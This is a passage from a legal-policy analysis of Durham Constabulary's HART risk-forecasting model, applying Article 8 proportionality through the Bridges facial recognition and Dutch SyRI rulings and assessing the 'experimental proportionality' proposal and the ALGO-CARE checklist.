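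Some researchers whom Urwin cites doubted that any such safeguard would be enough. In Philadelphia, ethical concerns had largely prevented the use of a random forest model built for decisions soon after arrest. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued that risk tools were the wrong way to reduce imprisonment because they would worsen racial imbalance. Kelly Hannah-Moffat, a Canadian criminologist, thought that forecasts might do more good soon after arrest than at sentencing. Checkpoint fits her suggestion better than most uses of risk scores, since people forecast as moderate risk were offered help. But if proxies for race had moved people from a minority group from moderate to high risk, they would have lost that offer.

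## What the courts require: Bridges and SyRI

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to private life, and the Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with that right. Police may interfere with private life if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as preventing crime. Judges use the proportionality test to decide whether it is necessary. No court seems to have ruled on HART, but in 2020 an English court and a Dutch court each ruled on another system that processed many people's data to pick out a few of them.

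### The four questions

The leading statement of the proportionality test comes from the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2). The Treasury had told financial institutions not to deal with an Iranian bank because it believed the bank was helping Iran's nuclear programme. Lord Reed, now the court's president, set out four questions, which he took from Canadian case law:

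1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance, or does the harm to the people it affects outweigh its likely benefit?

UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains that the whole court approved these questions but disagreed about the result. The majority struck down the Treasury's order, and Lord Reed dissented.

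A rational connection is easy to show, because the measure only has to further the aim logically. Lord Reed also warned judges not to press the search for a less intrusive measure too far, quoting an American judge's observation that an imaginative court can nearly always think of something slightly milder. The argument therefore tends to be mostly about the fair balance. In his May 2026 Oxford lecture, *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, Reed (2026) cited a Canadian chief justice's explanation that the other three questions depend on the purpose of the measure, and only the fair balance takes full account of the harm to people.

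A court weighs the harm of a measure against the benefit it will actually contribute. Frequent errors in a risk model reduce that benefit and add to the harm.

### How the Supreme Court has applied the test since 2024

The fullest recent guidance is in the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). Under the sanctions against Russia, ministers had frozen the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, and detained another man's yacht in London. The judges applied the same four questions and upheld both measures, by four to one in Shvidler's case.

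The UK Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an authority has violated a right, rather than only check that officials followed a proper process and reached a rational view. Judges still give the authority's opinion some weight, depending on the importance of the right, the degree of interference and how well placed the court is to judge. Ministers received wide latitude because the case concerned national security and foreign relations. A chief constable choosing software would be unlikely to receive as much.

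The majority accepted that sanctions were rationally connected to their aim if they plausibly contributed to it. They said a less direct connection may be enough when the public interest is very important, so an ordinary policing measure might need a stronger one. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the government had not shown a rational connection even in Shvidler's case. He also said that judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to ministers on whether a restriction of someone's liberty strikes a fair balance. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) treats his dissent as evidence of a sharp division over the judge's role.

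The case also clarified that appeal courts may either check the lower court's assessment of proportionality for significant errors or make a fresh assessment. A fresh assessment is more appropriate when the case raises a general principle or has major social or political significance. Reed explains that appeal judges can reassess proportionality because it is a question of law, and he cites two other recent Supreme Court cases, JR123 (2025) and ABJ (2026). He adds that courts take account of how carefully an authority considered proportionality before it acted. A force that wrote down its reasons when it adopted a tool would therefore be in a better position than one that worked them out for the trial.

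### "In accordance with the law"

Judges consider proportionality only if the interference is in accordance with the law. Reed gives the example of Craig, a 2022 case in which the United States wanted to extradite a man for alleged securities fraud. The British government had unlawfully failed to bring into force an extradition provision that Parliament had enacted. The Supreme Court allowed the man's appeal for that reason, without considering whether extradition would have been proportionate.

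Having a legal power to act is not enough to meet the requirement. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal adopted a summary of the principles from earlier cases. The rules must be public and clear enough for people to foresee how they might be affected. They must also limit officials' discretion, so that the scope of a power does not depend on the wishes of whoever is using it. The rules need not be in a statute, and a force's own policies can count as "law" if it publishes them and they operate within a wider legal framework.

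The law requires clear rules partly so that a court can examine proportionality. If a police force has never said whom it may target or why, nobody can tell whether it has gone further than necessary.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition at public events in May 2017. Cameras photographed everyone who came within range, and software turned each face into a set of measurements and compared it with the faces on a watchlist. If the similarity score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two images and decided whether to alert colleagues nearby. The force could change the threshold. A lower one would catch more wanted people but produce more false alarms, a trade-off similar to HART's weighting of errors. Over about 50 deployments the system may have scanned 500,000 faces. When it found no match, it deleted the person's data almost at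 once.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had filmed him twice, near a police van in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force could not check, because it would already have deleted his data, but it accepted his account. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he challenged both deployments and the continuing use of the system.

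Two High Court judges dismissed the whole claim in *R -v- The Chief Constable of South Wales Police and others* (2019). They agreed that scanning a face interferes with private life even if the police keep the data only for a moment, but held that the interference was lawful and proportionate. Bridges appealed on five grounds and won on three in August 2020, about a month before HART's more likely end date.

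| Ground of appeal | 2019 ruling | 2020 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The use was not "in accordance with the law" | Rejected | Succeeded |
| The use was disproportionate | Rejected | Rejected |
| The data protection impact assessment was defective | Rejected | Succeeded |
| The High Court should have ruled on the force's data policy document | No final decision on the document | Rejected |
| The force breached the public sector equality duty | Rejected | Succeeded |

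Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, calls this the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

### Too much discretion

The Court of Appeal accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it must be. To decide how precise the law on facial recognition had to be, the judges compared the technology with the police measures in two earlier cases. In Catt, the police had kept notes on a man with no convictions who regularly attended demonstrations, some of them disorderly. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that general data protection law and a police code of practice were enough to regulate those records. In S and Marper, the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted, and in 2008 the European Court of Human Rights found that this breached Article 8.

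The judges placed facial recognition between the two. The technology was new, and it processed sensitive data automatically. It also scanned large numbers of people, nearly all of no interest to the police.

On that basis, the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One of the force's documents allowed it to include "persons where intelligence is required", which could have meant anyone who interested the police. Another document omitted that category. On location, the force could point only to a statement that it had tested the system at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas, which did not limit where officers could use it. The judges suggested that a rule might, for example, require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be at the location.

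The High Court had taken into account that the system was still being trialled and that the force might improve its policies. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning, because an interference either is in accordance with the law or is not, and a trial of new technology must meet the same standard.

The impact assessment failed for the same reason. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires police to assess the risks to people's rights before they begin high-risk processing of personal data. South Wales Police had assumed in its assessment that it was complying with Article 8. Because it was not, it had not properly assessed the risks or planned how to deal with them.

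### Why the proportionality argument failed

The judges did not need to consider proportionality because they had already found the use unlawful, but they did so because they had heard full argument on it. The only dispute was about the fair balance. Bridges argued that the High Court should have weighed the effect on everyone the cameras scanned, not just on him. The Court of Appeal replied that the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication", and that the negligible effect on each person did not carry more weight just because many people were affected.

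The judges' reply is open to question, because the harm from mass scanning may lie partly in its scale. People may feel watched whenever they enter a city centre, and looking at one person at a time would leave that harm out. The judges accepted that it may be right to count everyone when someone challenges a general policy, but they did not do so here because Bridges had complained about two particular deployments and their effect on him.

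The finding would probably carry less weight today. The judges asked only whether the High Court's assessment was wrong, and did not make their own. Under the approach in Shvidler, a test case about a new police technology would be a strong candidate for a fresh assessment by the appeal court.

A police force that scores individuals could not rely much on the finding in Bridges, because the police kept nothing about him and took no action against him. A risk score stays on file, at least for a time, and is meant to influence how officers treat the person.

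### The duty to check for bias

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. This public sector equality duty grew out of the 1999 inquiry into the police response to the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager. The duty concerns process, not outcome, so Bridges had to show only that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased.

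The force relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 82 were right and 208 were wrong. People he classed as white north Europeans accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the wrong ones, and he concluded that he had seen no bias.

The Court of Appeal found this insufficient because nobody knew the ethnic make-up of the crowds. Only about three of the wrong alerts concerned people from other ethnic groups. If these people were 6% of those scanned, the software had wrongly flagged them a quarter as often as the average person. If they were 0.5%, it had wrongly flagged them three times as often. The review could not show which was true, and the force could not find out because it had deleted the data of everyone without a match.

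The judges accepted that deletion was a valuable safeguard, but the force could still have had the software tested. The manufacturer said it had trained the software on a balanced range of faces, but refused to release the details for commercial reasons. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that nobody could rule out bias without those details. The judges did not decide which side was right, but held that the force could not delegate its duty and that a supplier's confidentiality did not discharge it.

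Having an officer check every match also did not help the force's case, because people make mistakes too when they identify strangers, and the check would not reveal whether the software was biased. The judges added that the duty also applies during trials, when it may be even more important for an authority to gather the relevant information. They recognised that the duty requires only reasonable steps.

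This part of the judgment applies most directly to risk models, because its reasoning does not depend on cameras or biometric data. A force that buys or builds a model must investigate possible bias before and during its use, even without evidence of any. It cannot assume that a custody officer's final decision will remove the bias. The judges did not say what test would be enough or how much bias would be acceptable, or choose between equal error rates and calibration.

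### What Bridges left open

The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully. Neither side asked for anything more, and the judgment did not stop police from using the technology under better rules. Its use has since spread. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that the Metropolitan Police planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people had passed such cameras and police had made 173 arrests. Big Brother Watch wanted the force to wait until Parliament had legislated, and TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the government has promised legislation.

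For a scoring tool, the "who" and "where" questions would probably become whom officers may score and which decisions the score may affect. It is much less clear how detailed the rules would have to be. A model that draws on existing police records looks closer to Catt than to facial recognition, so general data protection law might be enough. But such a model also processes data automatically and produces new information about a person, neither of which was an issue in Catt. Catt also took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2019 that the police had interfered disproportionately with his private life. So even if general law is precise enough for a model built on police records, the use of those records can still fail the proportionality test.

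### SyRI and the secret model

Six months before the Bridges appeal, three Dutch judges considered SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system that did produce risk reports on individuals. The government used it to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Public bodies could pool up to 17 categories of data, including tax, housing and work records. The system compared the files, gave points for each risk indicator, with more for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a cut-off. Government analysts then checked the flagged cases and submitted a risk report on people they considered worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

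Civil society groups and a trade union federation sued. The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8.

In SyRI, the Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud was a sufficiently pressing aim. It did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked, although the claimants said that its projects had achieved nothing. Nor did it treat risk profiling as unlawful in itself. The law failed to strike a fair balance, mainly because of secrecy.

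The state had not disclosed the indicators, the cut-off or how it had validated the model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. In their view, the secrecy mattered under Article 8 because people could not defend themselves against a report without knowing what had produced it, and people who were never flagged could not tell whether the state had used their data properly. It also meant that nobody outside the government could confirm that the indicators were valid.

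Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts. The claimants argued that looking harder in these districts would find more irregularities and so confirm their reputation, which is close to the feedback loop that HART's designers described. The judges found a risk that SyRI might link people to fraud through bias about low income or an immigrant background, and they could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. They did not find that SyRI had actually discriminated. As in Bridges, the public authority lost because it could not show that it had controlled the risk of discrimination.

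The Hague District Court also objected to the amount of data. It was hard to think of any personal information that the law excluded, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data requested for it. Each participating agency assessed only its own files. The analysts' manual check for errors did not compensate for this, partly because how they made the final selection was also secret.

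The judges based their decision on these faults combined and did not hold that secrecy alone would always make such a system unlawful. They left room for other legal safeguards to make up for a model that outsiders could not inspect. They also declined to order the state to disclose the model, so the judgment does not give people a right to see the formula that scored them.

### How much weight SyRI has in England

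A Dutch trial court's ruling does not bind English judges. The Human Rights Act requires British courts to take account of the European Court of Human Rights' judgments, and Reed explains that they normally follow its "clear and constant" case law. The Act gives no such status to rulings by the courts of other member countries.

The ruling can still be persuasive because the Dutch judges were interpreting the same Article 8 and relied on S and Marper, which English courts must take into account. In that case the European court said that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. The Hague District Court acknowledged that the Netherlands had claimed no such role with SyRI, but held that the responsibility still applied.

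An English judge might hesitate over that step. Reed says that domestic courts have no role in developing new principles for interpreting the Convention, and the Court of Appeal thought S and Marper "far removed" from the facial recognition case. English judges also answer the four questions separately, whereas the Dutch judges weighed the safeguards together in the European court's looser style. The Dutch judges' points about secrecy would fit most easily into the question of fair balance. A force that refused to explain its model would struggle to prove the model's benefit, and the people scored would have little chance of correcting a mistake.

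Neither court had to decide how accurate a tool must be. In the Cardiff shopping street, eight of the system's ten possible matches were right and the police wrongly arrested nobody. In the SyRI case, the judges had no evidence of accuracy that they could check. The Court of Appeal said it may well be right in principle to count a deployment's anticipated benefits as well as its actual results, but it did not say how strong the evidence for an anticipated benefit has to be. The proposal to allow unproven tools as time-limited experiments tries to fill that gap.

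## The proposal to allow HART as a time-limited experiment

Two years before the Bridges appeal, Oswald and colleagues proposed "experimental" proportionality, a rule for police tools whose benefit had not been shown. It would let a force use such an algorithm under controls for a limited time while it found out whether the tool worked. Their case study was HART. Of the four authors, Urwin had run HART and Barnes had built it, while Marion Oswald and Jamie Grace are legal academics.

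### The argument

The proposal addresses a problem with applying Article 8 to new tools. A force must show that a tool's benefit justifies the intrusion, but it cannot fully measure the benefit until officers use the tool. If courts required proof of the benefit first, no force could lawfully gather that proof, and custody officers would go on relying on what Oswald and colleagues call "clouded, non-augmented decision-making".

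The authors also refer to "presumptions of proportionality", which suggests that a court would give the force the benefit of the doubt during the experiment. The time limit stops this from becoming permanent. A court would ask at the start whether the tool was promising enough, and the controls strict enough, to justify the experiment, and at the end whether the results justified the interference with people's privacy. On this reasoning, a force with no good results by then would have to stop using the tool.

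The time limit for HART could not have been short, because the model forecast two years ahead. A force that collected cases for one year would not have the last outcome until three years after it started. A 12-month licence would have expired before the force could confirm that any low-risk forecast was right.

The force would also have needed to decide in advance what counted as success. If showing officers the forecast changed the outcome for one arrested person in ten, and each of those people became ten percentage points less likely to reoffend (roughly Checkpoint's effect in its own trial), reoffending overall would fall by one point. A randomised trial would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting so small a change, and Durham scored only about 12,200 people in all. A trial could much more easily have shown whether the forecast changed officers'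 decisions, since about 700 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share offered Checkpoint. Durham therefore could not have met a court's demand for proof that crime had fallen, and proof that decisions had changed would not show that they had improved.

### The basis in common law

The article focuses on the common law, which judges develop through their rulings, and on judicial review, in which courts check whether public bodies have acted lawfully. Under the traditional test, from the 1947 Wednesbury case, a court intervenes only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Arshad and Simm (2015), in *At the core of the law*, described English courts as moving from this test towards the more demanding and structured test of proportionality.

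That move was incomplete. Elliott joked in the title of a November 2015 post on *Public Law for Everyone* that it would take more than five Supreme Court judges to bury Wednesbury, and he was still writing a primer on rationality review in 2025. The legal scholar Adam Ramshaw found that courts had not consistently applied any single model of proportionality, and that how strictly they scrutinised decisions depended on the source of the right at stake.

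The unsettled law left room for a new variant, which is strict or lenient depending on the test it is compared with. HART would have passed the Wednesbury test easily, because a reasonable chief constable could decide to try a model that had done better than simple guessing in 2013. The proposal is stricter than that test because it adds a time limit and requires evidence from the force. But under the Human Rights Act the court decides for itself whether an interference is justified, and a presumption in the force's favour makes it easier for the force to justify one. The Act applied to HART, so the proposal would have relaxed the standard.

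No British court had ruled on such a tool when the proposal was published. Grace (2019), in *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing*, still found no British ruling and turned to cases from Wisconsin, Canada and New Zealand. In the later Bridges appeal, the judges made no allowance for trials when they considered the need for clear rules or the public sector equality duty, which ruled out part of the proposal. Experimental proportionality could now help a force mainly with the fair balance part of the proportionality test, where the judges thought anticipated benefits might count.

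### ALGO-CARE

The proposed controls are a checklist called ALGO-CARE, after the initials of its eight headings. The table gives the main questions under each heading and how they apply to HART.

| Heading | Main questions | HART |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Does an officer keep the discretion to decide? | Custody officers decided, but Urwin had no figures on how often they went against the label. |
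| Lawful | What purpose justifies the tool? Is the interference necessary and proportionate? Can the force demonstrate an improvement? | The purpose was to find people suitable for Checkpoint. Durham had not shown that HART found them better than officers did. |
| Granularity | Are the categories fine enough to avoid "broad-brush" grouping? Are the data sound, and how often should the force refresh them? | Officers saw one of three labels, whether the winning margin was two votes or 417. The first version learned from records that ended in 2012. |
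| Ownership | Who owns the algorithm and the data? Who will maintain it? Do contracts restrict scrutiny? | The Mosaic code was a commercial product. The work of maintaining the model eventually led Durham to drop it. |
| Challengeable | What audits will look for bias? How will people learn that the force used the tool? | Durham published no test by ethnicity. |
| Accuracy | Does the design match the policing aim? Can the force justify the balance of errors and check accuracy periodically? | Durham weighted the errors to catch dangerous people, but used the moderate label to offer help. |
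| Responsible | Is the tool fair, transparent, ethical and in the public interest? | Urwin's thesis disclosed far more than is usual, but an arrested person could not have learned from it what had produced their own label. |
| Explainable | Can the force explain the rules and the effect of each factor? Can it call on an expert? | The vote counts did not show which predictors mattered. Barnes could have served as the expert. |

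The accuracy heading would have been the most useful to Durham, because the force could not have explained how its balance of errors served its aim without noticing that the two did not match.

Explainability would have been the hardest requirement to satisfy. The original checklist calls for information on the effect of each factor "in a similar way to a gravity matrix", the scoring aid custody officers already used. An officer can see how an offence scored on a gravity matrix, but HART's 4.2 million decision points provide no comparable explanation. A later version drops the comparison and recommends newer methods of making models interpretable.

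The checklist's "advisory" requirement is harder to satisfy than it sounds. In *Considering the 'FAT' implications of the use of machine learning*, a set of slides on fairness, accountability and transparency, Oswald quotes a police inspector in Avon and Somerset on officers' nervousness about defending a decision that goes against an algorithm. She also quotes research that people find it difficult to disregard a number even when they have credible information against it. Under the later notes to the checklist, forces should therefore consider whether a supposedly advisory score has undue influence in practice.

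ALGO-CARE is a checklist of questions with no pass mark. One question is whether the consequences of wrong forecasts are an "acceptable risk", but the checklist does not specify who decides or how much risk is acceptable. More surprisingly, although the checklist is meant to support time-limited use, it has no question about when the trial will end or which results would make the force stop.

### Who adopted it

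The ALGO-CARE checklist became better known than the legal idea behind it. Oswald and Urwin (2017) had already put it to the House of Commons science and technology committee. *ALGOCARE* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), an entry in a police online library, lists endorsements from the Business Change Council and the data analytics lead of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces. A review in September 2021 found the entry still current. A Sheffield Hallam University piece by Grace describes ALGO-CARE as the national standard for police algorithms across the UK.

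In October 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, repeated the recommendation in its *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics*. It reprinted the checklist and told forces to pay it specific attention when developing machine-learning tools. The guidance also fills some of the checklist's gaps. Under it, a force should plan its evaluation from the outset and, to keep using a tool, regularly satisfy itself that the tool is producing the intended results, has no unintended ethical consequences and remains necessary and proportionate.

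Neither the endorsement nor the guidance binds a force, so "national standard" overstates their effect. In *RUDI*, a newer framework for police algorithms, Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025) still complained that national guidance was lacking and that forces were proceeding in an exploratory way. Grace also came to want more than a voluntary checklist, arguing in a later book chapter that a statute should set minimum standards of transparency for such tools.

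No court seems to have adopted experimental proportionality. Grace and Oswald applied it to England's Covid-19 contact-tracing app in a January 2021 article, according to Grace's Sheffield Hallam University profile.

### Decisions the authors would exclude

Oswald and colleagues reject both experimental modelling and any presumption of proportionality for some decisions. They think these decisions affect society and individual welfare too much for an emerging technology to influence them, even as advice. Their examples are decisions that may affect the right to life, which Article 2 of the Convention protects, and the fundamentals of a fair trial.

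An experiment makes sense only if people can tolerate its failure, and nobody can compensate a person who dies because of a wrong forecast. But it is hard to define which decisions are about life, even for HART. Its high label covered murder and attempted murder, so a wrong forecast could affect whether someone lived or died. Oswald's slides list the police's positive duties under Articles 2 and 3, such as protecting people from lethal violence, among the rights that police algorithms affect. If any forecast of serious violence counted as a decision about life, the exclusion would cover most of what HART's designers wanted it to do.

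The fair-trial example raises a similar difficulty. Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)* argued that using a person's past data to predict future behaviour calls the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial into question. One could reply that HART affected only whether the police offered an alternative to prosecution, and that anyone who missed the offer and went to court would have had all the usual protections there. This reply works for Checkpoint, but it would work less well for the uses that Sherman had suggested, such as longer detention and remand, where an unconvicted person could lose their liberty because of a forecast. The proposal's examples do not include liberty, so it is unclear whether a force could experiment with such decisions.

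### Leniency where the evidence is weakest

Many critics would reverse the burden of proof under experimental proportionality, which treats weak evidence as a reason to permit a tool. Warso, writing on predictive policing and human rights, argues that courts should require evidence of a new technology's accuracy and effectiveness before accepting an interference as "necessary in a democratic society". Yeung and Harkens think the lack of any systematic evaluation of HART, the London Gangs Matrix and SyRI matters constitutionally because all three interfered with human rights. They conclude that the police should not use a tool if its developers cannot demonstrate that it complies with public law.

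As with bias, the authors answer that the existing system is also unproven, since no study had validated custody officers' judgement. This is a fair point about accuracy but a weaker one about intrusion, because HART used personal data in a new way and created a new piece of information about each person.

A better response to the critics is that a force needs live use only to learn how the forecasts affect officers' decisions. It can first test a model's accuracy on old records, as Urwin did with the 2013 data, and then run the model on new cases while hiding the forecasts, as Durham did from September 2016. Neither step lets a forecast affect anyone, although both process personal data. The circular problem is therefore real but smaller than it first seems, and a court could reasonably refuse any leniency until a force had completed both steps.

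The American legal scholar Joh (2025) shares the Durham proposal's premise that police are experimenting, but her conclusion is much less permissive. She compares police technology with research on human subjects and finds that some experiments should never have taken place, because they had no clear hypothesis, included little evaluation or failed to limit harm to vulnerable communities. She argues that the police would never test equipment vital to their own safety in this way. Her comparison suggests a stricter version of the Durham proposal, in which a force would have to state a hypothesis and a plan for limiting harm before it scored anyone.

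### Who judges the experiment

Yeung and Harkens' complaint that the article declared no conflict of interest matters here because Barnes and Urwin were proposing a legal standard under which a tool like theirs could be lawful before anyone had proved its value. The authors could answer that they hid nothing, since the article's 2017 listing gives Urwin's post at Durham Constabulary and Barnes's at Cambridge. Urwin had also published the results that showed HART's accuracy falling. Disclosing their jobs lets readers allow for the conflict, but it does not provide an independent judge.

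ALGO-CARE does not require independent evaluation. It includes a question on whether the force can check accuracy "reasonably periodically", which the builders could do themselves. The later notes add that a force could set up an ethics committee with independent members, and that contracts should require enough disclosure for a third party to investigate the tool in an adversarial setting. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation goes further for novel or high-risk projects. It advises forces to seek outside challenge before significant decisions and suggests arranging independent evaluation. Grace suggests that one such ethics committee may have prevented a later defeat in court when it delayed a police risk tool by asking for more clarity.

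Ministers have preferred to leave such judgments to the courts. According to Computer Weekly, Kit Malthouse, then policing minister, warned that legislation might stifle innovation and cited the ruling against South Wales Police as an example of existing scrutiny. That case depended on Edward Bridges, who knew that cameras had filmed him and had a campaign group's support. A person whom HART labelled high risk would have had to know about the label before challenging it in court.

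### Consent

Medical researchers normally get people's consent before experimenting on them. People who joined Checkpoint agreed to its contract, but there is no sign that Durham asked anyone for permission to score them. People labelled high or low risk had no chance to accept or refuse the contract through the trial route.

Those who proposed the experiment would probably reply that policing does not depend on each suspect's consent. Officers can make an arrest or search the force's records without it. People with long criminal records might also refuse to be scored, which would make the trial's sample unrepresentative. And someone in a cell who hopes to avoid prosecution could not consent very freely.

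These are good reasons not to require consent, but they do not justify keeping the use of HART secret from the people it scored. ALGO-CARE includes a question about how a force will notify people when an algorithm informs how it handles their case, and the later notes include a suggestion to tell their lawyers too. Fair Trials found it unclear whether the people HART scored had known about it or could appeal. Durham could have told people without weakening the experiment, because a person who learns of their label after the decision cannot change the record used to produce that label.

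### How Durham's trial compared

Durham's project was best controlled while it hid the forecasts. But the force says it was already using the moderate label then to recruit people for the Checkpoint trial, so the label was affecting some people's chance of avoiding prosecution. In 2019, more than two years after that recruitment began, Grace still called HART a trial and wrote that it would "eventually" advise custody officers.

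Durham does not seem to have announced an end date. The last people in Barnes's comparison came into custody in October 2017, so all the two-year outcomes were available by October 2019. The force then used HART for at least another 11 months or so, and no review of the results was published before it decided to stop. The public learned of HART's 53.8% accuracy only in January 2022, from press reports. Under a strict version of the proposal, someone should have examined that figure and the officers' 52.2% before the force continued to use the model.

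Nobody unconnected with the project seems to have run HART on Durham's data. Scantamburlo and colleagues examined the model from outside, as did Yeung and Harkens, who relied largely on public documents.

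## The proportionality test applied to HART

No court seems to have ruled on HART. Yeung and Harkens examine it alongside SyRI and the London Gangs Matrix, and report legal findings against the other two but none against HART. Kent and colleagues mention a Wisconsin judgment about COMPAS but no case about HART. Anyone applying the law to HART must therefore estimate what a judge would have decided, using the four questions from Bank Mellat and the evidence that Urwin and others published.

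### The rights involved

HART almost certainly interfered with the right to private life under Article 8. It used a person's arrests, home area and intelligence reports to produce a new forecast of their risk, which the police then acted on. In Bridges, the judges found an interference even in a face scan that the police deleted almost at once. Durham therefore probably could not have avoided the same finding by arguing that it was only rereading records it already held lawfully, though that might have made the interference less serious.

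Article 14 forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of other Convention rights, so it applies once Article 8 does. The evidence about ethnicity and poverty is probably too weak to prove a claim, but HART also used gender directly as a predictor. A man and a woman with otherwise identical records could get different labels, and so different chances of avoiding prosecution, because of their sex. The European Court of Human Rights normally demands very weighty reasons for such a difference. Durham's reason would have been accuracy, since women generally reoffend less than men. The force could have measured the effect of gender by changing that entry in a sample of records and running the model again.

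Article 6, the right to a fair trial, is a weaker basis for a claim because HART's label was not evidence in court, and a person who did not get into Checkpoint still had all the protections of an ordinary trial.

The right to liberty in Article 5 would matter only if a forecast had affected detention. Durham said that none did, and nothing published contradicts this. But the same custody officer decided on diversion, bail and detention, and an officer who had seen a "high" forecast might have found it hard to ignore. Yeung and Harkens explain that this would have been a problem because English law allows remand only where it is necessary, for example to prevent an offence on bail. HART forecast arrests over two years, so a "high" label would not have shown whether remand was necessary.

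### The legal basis

No statute authorised HART. Durham would have relied on the common law, under which judges have long accepted that police may collect and use information to prevent and detect crime. The High Court relied on that power in Bridges, reasoning that a live face scan was no different from a photograph taken by an officer on duty. The appeal was decided on the limits of the power, not its existence. Durham could similarly have argued that custody officers had always read a suspect's file and judged the risk.

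Yeung and Harkens call this kind of reasoning a "fallacy of equivalence". In their view, a computer that can profile everyone at once, by a method nobody can easily follow, is a different kind of power from an officer reading a file. They also point out that people tend to trust a machine's judgement over their own. They want Parliament to expressly authorise such tools whenever the technology increases the dangers, so that the public can debate them first. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it is a weaker guide to how an English judge would have ruled, because the High Court has already accepted the common-law power as a basis for using a more novel technology.

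The limits on the power would have caused Durham more trouble. In its favour, the force scored people only after an arrest, a much narrower group than everyone who walks past a camera, and Checkpoint had written entry criteria. However, HART scored only about a third of arrests, and there seems to be no published rule for which ones. No published policy seems to have ruled out the wider uses Sherman had suggested, such as remand. An arrested person could also hardly have foreseen that the police would use a marketing company's classification of their neighbourhood. If a judge had found these rules too loose, Durham would have lost before the court reached proportionality.

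### The aim and the rational connection

Article 8 recognises preventing crime as an aim, and it is clearly important enough to justify some interference. Urwin also hoped that such models would reduce demand on the police and the courts when budgets were falling. Saving money alone would have been a weaker justification.

The harder issue is whether the label served Durham's aim. The 2013 test gives the share of people in each group whom police rearrested within two years.

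| Label | Any new arrest | Arrest for a serious offence |
|---|---|---|
| High | 87.9% | 33.8% |
| Moderate | 73.4% | 9.6% |
| Low | 21.4% | 2.4% |
| All custody events | 60.2% | 11.9% |

The moderate label helped if the aim was to give a limited number of places to people who would otherwise reoffend. It raised the share of likely reoffenders from 60% to 73% while leaving out the group most often arrested for serious offences. The rule made less sense if the aim was public safety, because people with a low label were the safest, and admitting them would have cut the share of eligible people later arrested for a serious offence from 9.6% to 6.9%. Yeung and Harkens also point out that the error Durham feared most, a low label for a dangerous person, made no difference to who could enter Checkpoint.

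Kent and colleagues distinguish a risk assessment, which is meant to prevent harm, from a needs assessment, which identifies help that a person may benefit from. Durham used HART, a risk assessment, to choose people for a programme built around needs assessment. The navigators assessed people's needs only after Durham had used HART's label to exclude everyone outside the moderate group.

These flaws would probably not have defeated Durham at this stage. The law sets no minimum accuracy, and in Shvidler the majority accepted a measure that plausibly contributed to its aim. HART's small advantage in 2016 and 2017 over labelling everyone moderate risk was a connection, though a weak one. A judge who took Lord Leggatt's stricter view might have asked for evidence that the label led the force to choose more suitable people for Checkpoint, and Durham had none.

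### Less intrusive ways to reach the same aim

A court would next have asked whether Durham could have achieved as much with less interference. There were at least four possible alternatives.

Kent and colleagues criticise tools that need more than 100 pieces of information when fewer would predict equally well, and they report that age and sex are consistently among the strongest predictors of reoffending. Most of HART's predictors came from records of past offending that an officer could read anyway, so removing some of those would have done little for anyone's privacy. The Mosaic code and the count of intelligence reports were more intrusive, because one came from a marketing database and the other from unproven suspicions. Durham dropped Mosaic in 2018. The force could also have built a version without the intelligence count and measured the loss of accuracy. Without that test, it would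 have struggled to prove that it needed the count.

A simpler model would have processed much the same data, so it would have been no less intrusive in that respect, but people could have understood and challenged it more easily. Kent and colleagues contrast HART with OASys, the probation service's system in England and Wales, whose regression models let its designers report how much each factor contributes. They argue that publishing a random forest's code does not make this possible. Durham could have built a simpler model from the same 104,000 custody events and compared the two, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

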